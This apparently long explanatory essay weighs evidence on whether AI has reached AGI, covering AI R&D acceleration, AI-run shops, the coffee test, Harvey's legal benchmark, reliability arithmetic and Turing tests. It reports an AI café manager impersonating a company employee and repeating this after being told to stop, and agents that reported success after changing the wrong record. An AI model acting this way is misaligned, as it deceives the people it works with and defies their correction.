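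The best evidence on the other side concerns how much AI speeds up human researchers without replacing them. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's summary of the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that on a naive extrapolation AI may be less than a year from fully improving itself. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

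Even if the estimate is right, AI that doubles the speed of a staff may still be unable to replace them. Figures from Anthropic, which Wiblin discusses, suggest what the researchers still contribute. Anthropic looked back at cases where its researchers thought they had taken a wrong direction, and found that Claude Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, AI improved on their choice only 20% of the time. Other AI models judged the choices with the benefit of hindsight. By July Claude was writing 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted, so the ability to choose what to work on and notice when a result is false would now be a better sign than coding that Cotra's milestone is close.

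### Running a shop

In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says one reason Claude Opus 4.5 was not AGI is that it could not run a vending machine at a profit. Profit is a good test of AI because it is hard to dispute. It also depends on many abilities at once, from choosing stock to noticing that a supplier charges too much, and the manager has to work out which ones are needed at any given time.

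Wiblin describes three trials, with results as of early July 2026. The first is a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. The other two are real businesses that the company Andon Labs set up and put under AI management.

| Trial | Starting money | Later balance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vending machine | $500 | About $10,000 at the end for recent models; the creators think a good human player would exceed $60,000 |
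| Café in Stockholm | $18,000 | $2,000 after two months |
| Shop in San Francisco | $94,000 | $64,000 after about three months |

Only the simulation, of the three, has a human comparison, and that is an estimate. The simulation also rewards some odd behaviour, since the best strategy apparently involves persuading suppliers to provide stock almost for free and selling only high-margin goods such as family-sized bags of crisps. Some newer models scored lower because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically, so a low score may partly reflect honesty rather than poor management.

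Mona, the AI in charge of the Stockholm café, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside, using a floor plan it had invented. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and when told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. It ordered 120 eggs although the café could not cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering coffee or food. The café sold $10,378 of coffee and pastries. If all of that went into its account, the café spent about $26,000 in two months, or two and a half times what it earned. Some of this was presumably one-off opening costs, but at the same rate the remaining $2,000 would have lasted about a week.

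The San Francisco shop, run by a version of Claude that its operators call Luna, handled day-to-day business better. Luna's best-known mistake was to order too many toilet seats for the shop's bathroom and offer the spares to customers. Wiblin thinks its main weakness was that it gave almost no thought to strategy, and attributes most of the lost money to the city's high rents. In September the Chinese news site Huxiu reported a larger loss, $62,000 in the shop's first four months. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) mentions overdue rent and a manager that granted staff leave too readily. The overdue rent may explain part of the difference between the two reports, because an unpaid bill adds to a loss but doesn't change the bank balance.

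Neither business has a human baseline, which would require giving a person the same premises and budget. Many new cafés fail under human owners, and a skilled shopkeeper paying the same rent might also have lost money. But the invented floor plan and the unusable eggs are failures regardless of the rent, and a human manager who impersonated a colleague twice would probably be fired.

The AI Village, a project that sets models to work on public tasks, has had similarly modest results. Over one to two years its models raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 of merchandise and organised a 23-person gathering in a San Francisco park. Earlier models tended to forget what they were doing, while newer ones spend too long planning. Wiblin describes the trend across all these trials as "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". He would take a profitable AI-run shop as a strong sign that AI was close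 to doing entire jobs.

### Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen

People made the coffee that Mona ordered, and a well-known test of AGI is whether a robot could do that job. According to *What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, Goertzel and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a robot should "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee". It would have to identify the machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in a cabinet. The idea came from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who predicted in a July 2007 interview with *PC World* that nobody would ever build a robot that could do this.

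Most of the difficulty in Wozniak's prediction comes from his requirement that the setting be "unfamiliar". A café machine that makes espresso at the press of a button fails the test, and so does a robot that has practised for weeks in the same kitchen. A video of a household robot pouring a cup therefore proves little unless viewers also know whether the robot had seen that kitchen before, whether a person was steering it remotely, and how many failed attempts its makers left out.

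Even a real success might be weaker evidence of AGI than it seems. MIRI gives the example of self-driving cars, which an AI scientist of the 1960s might have taken for proof of AGI. Google got its early cars to work partly by mapping nearly every road in advance. A robot company could similarly store the instructions for every coffee machine on sale in the United States. The robot would be useful, but its success at making coffee would be weaker evidence that it could work out how to use an unfamiliar device.

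The Stockholm café's operators relied on people to make coffee, which doesn't show that robots were unable to do it in 2026. But the café illustrates how differently AI can perform on the administrative and physical parts of one job. Software that can deal with Swedish officials is easy to copy, while each additional robot has to be built. When Cotra wrote her forecasts for 2026, she put the world's output of humanoid robots at only about 10,000.

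Some definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks, which is reasonable because a system can fail at them without lacking intelligence. A surgeon who loses the use of both hands still understands surgery. A robot may drop a cup because of a fault in its fingers, which a better model would not fix. Amodei also gives a practical reason, which is that the powerful AI he describes can direct people and existing machines, so it needs no body of its own.

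Leaving out all physical work goes too far, though, if the claim is that AI can do most jobs. It also removes a good test of reasoning, because finding the coffee and understanding the buttons are mental tasks. To test reasoning separately from physical skill, an evaluator could give an AI a live video feed from a stranger's kitchen and let it direct a person who follows every instruction literally. If the person makes a cup of coffee and a robot running the same AI does not, the problem is more likely to be the robot's body.

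### Outdoing every expert, and surviving without people

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 included two milestones that she considered less likely than automated AI research. The first is AI that achieves ambitious long-term goals in any field better than the world's leading expert, at similar cost and in similar time. A single system would have to be a better physicist than Einstein and a better statesman than Kissinger. She gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2026, mainly because AI research might become fully automated around the middle of the year and progress might then accelerate sharply.

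This standard is stricter than Amodei's because "any field" allows no exceptions, while "most relevant fields" allows many. A claim that a system meets it is easy to refute, since one failure is enough. AI now does better than people at finding proofs of open problems, but a system that manages a shop and can't pay the rent still falls short. Confirming the claim is very hard because someone would have to check every field, and the results of a long-term plan in statecraft or business may take decades to appear.

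The second milestone, much harder than the coffee test, is a population of AI systems that could sustain itself. If every human died tomorrow, the AIs and their machines would keep running and making more copies of themselves indefinitely. To avoid shutting down, they would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Eventually they would run short of some material and have to invent a substitute.

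Cotra gave self-sufficient AI a 2.5% chance by the end of 2026. She thinks it might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Unlike most definitions of AGI, hers depends on what people have built as well as on what AI could do in principle. AI that could run power stations would not meet her definition if people still ran them. She defends this by arguing that companies will race to automate their own production as soon as AI can handle it, so the gap between ability and use should be short.

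She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows how much the system depends on the few people who remain. To reduce that uncertainty without waiting for a catastrophe, engineers could lock everyone out of one chip factory and its power station for a year and count how often people had to go back in.

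## How to turn a vague claim into one that can be checked

The claim that AI can do a lawyer's job is hard to prove or disprove when people haven't agreed on what evidence would settle it. If a model cites a court case that doesn't exist, a believer can say that a better model wouldn't have done so, while a sceptic can dismiss even a flawless contract by saying that contracts were never the hard part.

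Forecasters catch vague claims with a thought experiment called the clairvoyance test. A claim passes if someone who knew everything that will ever happen could judge it true or false without asking what it meant. The claim that AI will do a lawyer's job by 2028 fails, because the clairvoyant would first have to ask which AI, which lawyer and which parts of the job.

A claim can pass this test and still be useless. Whether some unreleased model could have passed the New York bar exam last Tuesday has a definite answer, but outsiders have no way to learn it. A checkable claim also has to rest on evidence that the people settling the dispute can get.

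### Serious possibilities

Vague words can mislead even professional analysts. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. When he asked the members of the office's board for their own figures, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to an account quoted in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018).

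Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, argued for using a few expressions with agreed odds. He describes an officer briefing colleagues on photographs of a new airfield. The officer gives the length of the runway, which is a fact, and says that the airfield is "almost certainly" military, which is a judgement that could turn out wrong. He then says it is "possible" that the enemy will make it part of a network of bases, which no later event could refute. Wark, in *Def of Estimative Expressions*, reports a survey in which intelligence analysts broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed about many other words.

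The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run tournaments in which forecasters must give numbers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, 2014) notes that the world outside such tournaments offers "lots of rhetorical cover for concealing forecasting failures". A single event can't prove a 70% forecast wrong, but if someone gives 70% to a hundred events and only thirty happen, the forecasts were too high.

### Eight things to fix

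A claim about what AI can do becomes checkable once it specifies eight things: the system, the task, the people the system is compared with, the help and tools allowed, the time and money budget, the success rate, the date, and who judges. For the lawyer example, many of these details can come from the Legal Agent Benchmark, which the legal software company Harvey released in May 2026.

The claim should name a model, its version and its settings, and refer to that same system throughout. If it says only "AI", a believer can respond to one system's failure by pointing to another system. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, found that one Claude model led on corporate transactions and another on tax. Someone making a claim about "AI" could cite both results, even though no single model achieved them.

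Specifying the task takes the most work. Lawyers, for example, interview clients, negotiate, argue in court and write many documents. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 227 lawyers, consultants and financial analysts for *APEX-Agents* and found that they spent only 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs. Much of the rest went on meetings, messages and administration. If a claim doesn't specify the task, whoever makes it can choose the part of the job that went well.

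The example covers only documents that a partner in a large firm would ask a junior lawyer to write. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one such task. A fictional software company is for sale at $458 million, and some of its contracts have clauses that apply when the company changes owners. The AI has to find those clauses among eight important contracts and various other files, judge the risk to the deal and write a memo for the board. Graders check the memo against 57 yes-or-no criteria about nine problems that the test's makers planted. The claim covers all 120 tasks in Harvey's private test set, which spans 24 areas of law, so that nobody can pick a convenient memo.

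"A lawyer" could be a trainee or a partner with thirty years' experience. The published results for this benchmark include no lawyers, which is a serious gap because a competent associate could easily miss one criterion out of 57. The example uses twenty associates with three to five years' experience, none of whom helped to write the tasks.

Help and tools include anything that a person does for the system. If an engineer picks out the relevant contracts, or rewrites the instruction after a bad first draft, the memo is partly the engineer's work. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an independent run of Harvey's test, gives models tools to read and edit files and run commands, but no internet access. The associates should work under the same restriction, even though this makes the test less realistic, since they would normally search a legal database.

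A claim should state a budget, because otherwise a believer can blame any failure on too little computing power. The best model in Harvey's first results cost about $51 and took 22 minutes per task. In November, on a revised version of the test, Meta's Muse Ember completed a larger share of the tasks for 12 cents each. People's time should also be measured rather than estimated. Experts guessed that a sample of the tasks in *APEX-Agents* would take an average of 1.70 hours each, but the professionals who then did them needed 1.37. The budget should also limit the number of attempts, since the best of twenty memos may be much better than a typical one.

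The word "can" leaves the success rate unspecified. In Vals AI's results for 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks, because a task counts as complete only if the document meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, since either missing risk could change the price. Partial credit is still informative if a person will correct the work anyway, as with the expense claims in *OSWorld 2.0*. With only 120 tasks, the margin of error on the 27.1% is about eight percentage points either way, so Gemini's lead over Muse Ember, which completed 25.0%, may be luck.

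A prediction without a date can never be proven wrong, because it might still come true later. Claims about the present also need a date, because "current AI" refers to different systems after each new release.

The judge should be neither the system nor its maker. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents sometimes changed the wrong record in a company's database and still reported success. Breaking the work into narrow criteria makes judges more consistent. In *APEX-Agents*, an AI judge gave the same answer as human experts on 736 of 747 criteria. But narrow criteria catch only the mistakes their writers anticipated, which is a reason to have lawyers read the whole document as well.

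The rewritten claim now takes a paragraph:

> Gemini 4 Argon gets one attempt at each of Harvey's 120 private tasks, with Vals AI's tools, no internet, no human help, and an average of at most $15 and one hour per task. Twenty associates with three to five years' experience divide the same tasks among themselves, with the same files, no internet and at most eight hours per task. Three senior lawyers grade every document against Harvey's criteria without knowing who wrote it, and the majority decides. The claim is true if, by 31 March 2027, Gemini has met every criterion on at least as many tasks as the associates have.

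Two strangers given this paragraph and the graded documents would reach the same verdict. They would also notice that the paragraph doesn't cover clients or courts, which the original sentence seemed to include.

### Changing one item at a time

Nobody has published the associates' half of this trial, but Vals AI has published something close to Gemini's half. We can therefore check a simpler claim that replaces the associates' score with a fixed threshold of 25% and the lawyers with Vals AI's two AI judges. The claim is that on 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon completed at least 25% of the tasks for at most $15 each. It is true, because Gemini completed 27.1% at $10.55 each. Each row of the table changes one part of this claim and keeps the rest the same as far as the published results allow.

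| Item | Change | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-6.2 Astra | False: 16.3% |
| Task | Argue a motion before a judge | Untested |
| People | The associates' own score replaces the 25% bar | Unknown: true if they complete 20%, false if they complete 40% |
| Help and tools | No tool for running commands | Probably false, since the instructions for making Word files rely on it |
| Budget | At most $5 per task | False |
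| Success rate | At least half of the tasks | False |
| Date | 26 May 2026 | False: the best model tested by then completed 7.1% |
| Judge | A stricter panel that rejects three more documents | False: 24.6% |

Changing the judges can also change which model looks better. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran Harvey's private tasks with different software and three different AI judges, and gave no credit for any document with a fabrication serious enough to mislead the reader. Meta's Muse Wonder Full beat GPT-6.2 Astra 23.3% to 16.3% in Vals AI's results, but lost 13.1% to 15.0% in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. The different software may explain part of the reversal, but Muse Wonder Full also made about ten times as many serious fabrications per task as GPT-6.2 Astra. A lawyer who has to sign the memo would probably care more about those than about an unmet criterion.

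### Once, usually, reliably, unchecked

"AI can write this memo" may mean that a system has written a good one once, that it usually does, that it does so reliably, or that lawyers send its memos out without reading them. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks a flight successfully 70% of the time. In three attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 34% chance of succeeding every time.

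Real systems show the same gap. Li and colleagues gave models 507 office tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, and ran each task twenty times. The developer of Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, could truthfully advertise any of three success rates from this test. The model solved 89% of the tasks at least once, 52% of its attempts succeeded, and it solved 11% of the tasks all twenty times.

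An average can also make a system look less dependable than it is. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would probably not have succeeded twenty times out of twenty on any of them. But it did so on 47.5% of the tasks, because its failures were concentrated in the others. A company that knew in advance which tasks the system could do reliably could assign it those.

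An agent's ability to predict whether it will succeed at a task is separate from its ability to do the task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure whether an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures, whether it behaves the same way on repeated runs, and whether it copes with rephrased instructions or faulty tools. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

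Whether people rely on a system without checking depends partly on the people. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) considers Astra already very useful if an experienced lawyer supervises it, and asks when lawyers will need only "a quick once-over to be sure". A careless firm might skip the check now, while a careful one might keep it long after errors become rare. How rare errors need to be depends on the damage they could do. American aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, while a typo in an internal memo hardly matters. A checkable version of this claim would state how many documents left a firm unread and how many of those later caused a loss.

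### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a task has n steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p to the power n. A 20-step task therefore has a 36% chance of success if each step has a 95% chance, and an 82% chance if each step has a 99% chance.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that a task can have ln(s)/ln(p) steps before the chance of success falls to a given level s, where p is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance, that is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a benchmark of short questions, but it allows tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

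The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error and that errors are never corrected. The first assumption fails for legal documents. Harvey's public tasks have 60 criteria on average. If the private tasks have about as many, and Gemini had missed each criterion independently 3.7% of the time, about 10% of its documents would have been perfect. In fact, 27.1% were, so its misses must have clustered in the harder documents.

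A model's earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 rounds. When the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem.

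Correction works in the opposite direction, and its effect can be enormous. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. With twenty discs it takes just over a million moves. Their system asks a model for each move separately, and repeats the question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins the vote with probability

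p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If each vote is right 99% of the time and a move needs a lead of four votes to win, the wrong move wins about once in 96 million decisions, so the system should solve the whole puzzle about 99% of the time. Without voting, its chance of solving the puzzle is effectively zero. The real system completed all the moves without a mistake.

Voting removes random slips but not shared misunderstandings. In the puzzle, the researchers supplied the strategy, and each position has one correct next move. If a model misreads an ambiguous clause in a contract, a hundred copies of it may make the same mistake and agree unanimously. Rereading a draft and fixing it, as lawyers usually do, does seem to help AI. In Harvey's first results, agents that checked a draft and then revised it completed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average, which is a lot when the best model completes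 only 7.1%. But those agents may also have been better in other ways.

### Misleading failures and misleading successes

No AI has won a jury trial, but courts generally allow only lawyers to speak for a client, so nobody has tried. The lack of a win is therefore not evidence that AI would lose. Nobody has compared AI with associates on Harvey's tasks either, so we don't know whether it is better or worse than lawyers at them. A record of results needs a separate entry for "never tried", because readers tend to fill in a blank with what they already expect, whether that is failure or easy success.

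Faults in the test cause some recorded failures. Before the November results, Harvey removed 17 criteria from its private tasks because no answer could satisfy them. Since one impossible criterion makes a whole task impossible, a perfect lawyer might previously have scored as little as 86%. Vals AI also found and fixed a fault that kept the judges from seeing tracked changes in Word documents. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), a document needs exactly the right filename, so an excellent memo would fail under the wrong name, which is a real mistake but doesn't show poor legal work. The associates would also help find faults like these, since a task that none of them can complete is probably broken.

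Successes can mislead if the model has seen the test. Ng (2026) points out in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that almost all benchmarks fix their questions in advance, so developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly. Harvey has published 1,250 tasks with their criteria, and anyone can train a model on them, so the scores come from private tasks. But the private tasks closely resemble the public ones, so a model trained enough on the public ones could get very good at this type of document without getting better at the rest of a lawyer's work.

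Ng proposes a test in which a judge designs several days of work for a remote worker, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. The judge reveals the tasks only when the test begins, so nobody can practise for them. The AI passes if it does as well as a skilled person. This guards well against leaks, but the result depends more on the judge, because one judge may design a much easier test than another. Giving the same secret tasks to the AI and several professionals would partly solve this.

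A demonstration chosen by the seller proves only that the system did the task once. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch video shows Astra formatting a legal contract. There is no reason to think the video misrepresents what Astra did. But a system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts, and a viewer who sees only a success can't tell that system from one that never fails. The company could easily fix this by letting an outsider choose the contract or by publishing every attempt.

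### Does precision change the subject?

A test on 120 documents can't fully answer whether AI will replace lawyers. Clients pay lawyers partly for knowing when to walk away from a deal or noticing that a witness is hiding something, and no memo test measures that. Alexander (2026), who works for a company that sells legal AI, argues in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that a high score means little if the tasks don't capture how legal work unfolds. Once a test becomes well known, developers also have a reason to focus on raising their scores rather than improving the AI's legal work.

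Since nobody can answer the vague question directly, it is better to use several proxies, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the ability of interest. In the lawyer example, these could be the documents, an interview with an actor who plays a client and hides an awkward fact, and whether insurers will cover unreviewed AI advice at the same price as a lawyer's. Each has a different flaw. Models may have practised on similar documents, actors are not clients, and insurers may be slow to change. But practice at memos helps a model little with the actor, and neither of those tests affects how quickly insurers change. A system that passes all three is therefore much less likely to have passed because of a flaw in the tests. Five memo benchmarks would offer much less protection, since they would probably share the same flaws.

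Proxies can also be chosen systematically. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three forecasters with excellent records about the risks of AI. From the interviews they drew 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views, and they estimated how useful each answer would be. The same method would work for a believer and a sceptic arguing about lawyers. Before any test is run, each says which results would change their mind and by how much, and they drop any test that would change neither person's mind. They still need a rule for mixed results, as does every forecasting question that defines AGI by several criteria. If the sceptic can't name any result that would change their mind, more precise wording won't settle the argument.

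## Forecasting questions that define AGI by a list of tests

Anyone who asks forecasters when AGI will arrive has to decide what would count as AGI. The usual solution is to pick a few tests and wait for one system to pass all of them.

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI compared four tests that could each serve alone as an operational definition of AGI, meaning one based on something people could observe. He listed them in apparent order of difficulty: a Turing test, the coffee test, a university degree and an employment test that covers whole jobs.

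Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Muehlhauser chose a demanding version from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots. To win its $100,000 award, a program would probably have had to fool half the judges during 30 minutes of free conversation, while also interpreting sound and pictures. By 2013, no program had won even the $25,000 silver prize.

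Under Goertzel's robot college student test, AGI exists once a robot can enrol at a university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and earn a degree. A degree covers more material than a conversation, and examiners mark the answers instead of looking for signs of a machine. But universities design exams for people, and a model trained on textbooks and thousands of past papers may pass them without a graduate's other abilities. The test's difficulty therefore depends heavily on what "in the same way as humans" requires. It would be much harder if the robot had to attend laboratory classes, work in groups and remember in its third year what it learned in its first than if it only had to pass written exams.

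Muehlhauser also cited the history of chess as a warning. Researchers wrongly assumed that machines, like people, would need general abilities to play chess well. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that anyone who built a good chess machine would apparently have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor", though they added that there might be a trick to it, as different from human thought as a wheel is from a leg. In 1976 I. J. Good still believed that a program of grandmaster strength would bring the world "within an ace" of ultraintelligence. Machines overtook the best players in the late 1990s, but general intelligence did not follow.

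### Two lists of four tests

A list of very different tests makes this mistake less likely, because one trick probably won't work on all of them. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast events, has two questions that use such lists. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets a lower bar than *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020).

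| Ability | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas | An average of 90% on a test of many academic and professional subjects |
| Problem-solving | A 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics, part of a US university entrance exam | 90% of interview-level programming problems solved at the first attempt |
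| Action | Learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that grammar alone cannot resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", readers need common sense to know that "it" is the trophy.

Both questions require one unified system, so a set of specialised programs behind a single interface would not count. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the stronger question on the play-money betting site Manifold, gives examples of what a unified system should be able to do: explain its reasoning on the knowledge test, or name objects while it assembles the car.

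The stronger question can resolve in three ways. Someone may demonstrate a system that meets all four criteria, a system's developers may make a "confident credible statement" that it could meet them, or the question's author and two AI experts of his choice may decide by majority vote. The remarks by OpenAI's president in September 2026 don't qualify as such a statement, because he mentioned no criteria.

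### Recent Turing tests

Language models can now pass as human in short conversations with ordinary judges. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), 284 students and online workers took turns as judges and as the people being judged. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games, so they were not just guessing.

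A perfect imitation of a person would win only half the time. GPT-4.5 won more often because judges compare what they read with their own idea of how people write, which real people don't always fit. The researchers had told the model to act as an introverted young person who uses slang. With minimal instructions, it won only 36% of its games. In a later experiment with 15-minute games, GPT-5 won 59% with the same persona.

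Few judges tested intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of the shorter games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. When a witness didn't know something, that was a good reason to judge it human.

Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result with GPT-4 and no time limit. Only one participant mistook the model for a person. The longer time or the older model could explain the difference. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit but used a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, and held the test in Finnish. They had predicted that the model would fail because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English. The judges were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in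 three. They did worse than chance when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish for a sign of a human.

These games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked an average of only five questions, and each judge was also answering another judge's questions. The sample of 33 definite verdicts is also small enough that judges who would be right about 65% of the time in the long run could have produced this result.

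Other experiments have gone beyond text. The company Tavus says its model fooled 26 of 54 people (48%) in a one-minute video call, up from 2.4% for its previous system, according to 上观新闻's *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026). *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests on six tasks, including conversation, image captioning and word association.

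Whether any of this satisfies the weaker question depends on how closely a test must resemble the Loebner contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 essay, describes the 2018 final. Four judges each spent four rounds of 25 minutes questioning one program and one person, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The essay argues that this is the hardest of that question's four criteria, because a skilled judge who finds a weak point can keep probing it. GPT-5 fooled its judges often enough, but those judges were online workers who had 15 minutes each.

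The outcome under the silver rule also depended partly on chance. If each of four judges had given one verdict, a program indistinguishable from a person would still have fooled fewer than two of them 31% of the time. The essay also quotes Steve Worswick, who made the winning chatbot of 2018, on how a program can seem too clever. A person asked for Norway's population will probably say "no idea", so a program that gives the exact figure looks less human.

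The organisers have since discontinued the Loebner Prize. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) therefore resolved as "Ambiguous", and the weaker AGI question now depends on someone's judgement of what would have won the silver medal.

None of these experiments meets the stronger question's conversation test, which lasts two hours and includes images and audio. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029 for a similar test.

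### Which other criteria AI has met

Blockchain News reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, judged in February 2026 that AI had met every criterion of the weaker question except Montezuma's Revenge. Some of the evidence is less clear. GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas in OpenAI's 2020 paper, though much stronger models have followed. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics in 2023, which OpenAI put at about the 89th percentile. But the question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet was probably trained on more.

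In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground maze of traps and locked doors. The game is hard for programs that learn by trial and error, because a player must make many correct moves before scoring any points. Specialised programs mastered it years ago, but they needed far more practice than the question's limit of 100 hours and could do nothing else. GPT-6 Astra may well be able to learn it. AGI Society notes that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels in the unfamiliar games of ARC Prize's third benchmark. Unlike Montezuma's Revenge, though, those games don't require quick reactions.

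On the stronger question, models have probably met the two written criteria. OpenAI's o1 averaged more than 90% on the knowledge test in 2024. Manifold's copy of the rules also requires 75% in every subject, while the February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires only the average. The difference matters because errors in one subject's answer key could keep even a perfect system below 75% in that subject. For programming, models that can convert millions of lines of code should be able to solve most interview problems. This is an inference, since developers now mostly publish results on harder tests.

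A language model can't attempt the model car test without a robot, so progress in conversation, knowledge and coding is weak evidence of when a system will pass it.

### Why the hardest test sets the date

Suppose that AI has a 90% chance of passing each of three tests by 2030 and a 30% chance of passing a fourth, and that the four results are independent. The chance that it passes all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.22.

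If the three easier tests became certain, the combined chance would rise from 22% to only 30%. If the hardest test became as easy as the others, it would rise to 66%. A forecaster should therefore spend most of their time on the hardest test, even if it has the least to do with intelligence. The results are not actually independent, since better models tend to do better at everything, so the combined chance can be higher than 22%, but never higher than the 30% for the hardest test alone.

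The number of tests a system must pass matters as much as the choice of tests. If three passes out of four were enough, the chance in this example would be 80%. Requiring every pass guards against counting a narrow success, like chess, as AGI, but a single odd item can delay the date for years. A prediction with several parts can also be mostly right and still fail. The annual *State of AI Report* judges each of its own forecasts by all of its conditions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that of its ten predictions from the previous year, two came true, five came partly true and three failed.

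Requiring one unified system makes the questions even stricter. The best-known results for the weaker question come from several models: GPT-3 for the schemas, GPT-4 for the SAT and GPT-4.5 for conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time Jones and Bergen ran their longer games, so nobody can now test it on Montezuma's Revenge. AGI Society's entry for Astra under the Turing test refers to evidence from earlier GPT models. A newer model that can do everything its predecessors did would presumably pass the same tests, but someone still has to run them, and AI companies have little to gain from publishing Atari scores.

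### How the forecasts moved

The community median is the date by which forecasters collectively think there is an even chance that a system will have met the criteria. The Decoder reported that the median for the weaker question was at one point January 2026, about 25 years sooner than the community had predicted in early 2020. The question was still open after that month passed. The table shows later medians from copies of the Metaculus pages.

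| Date of forecast | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| End of August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| Around November 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

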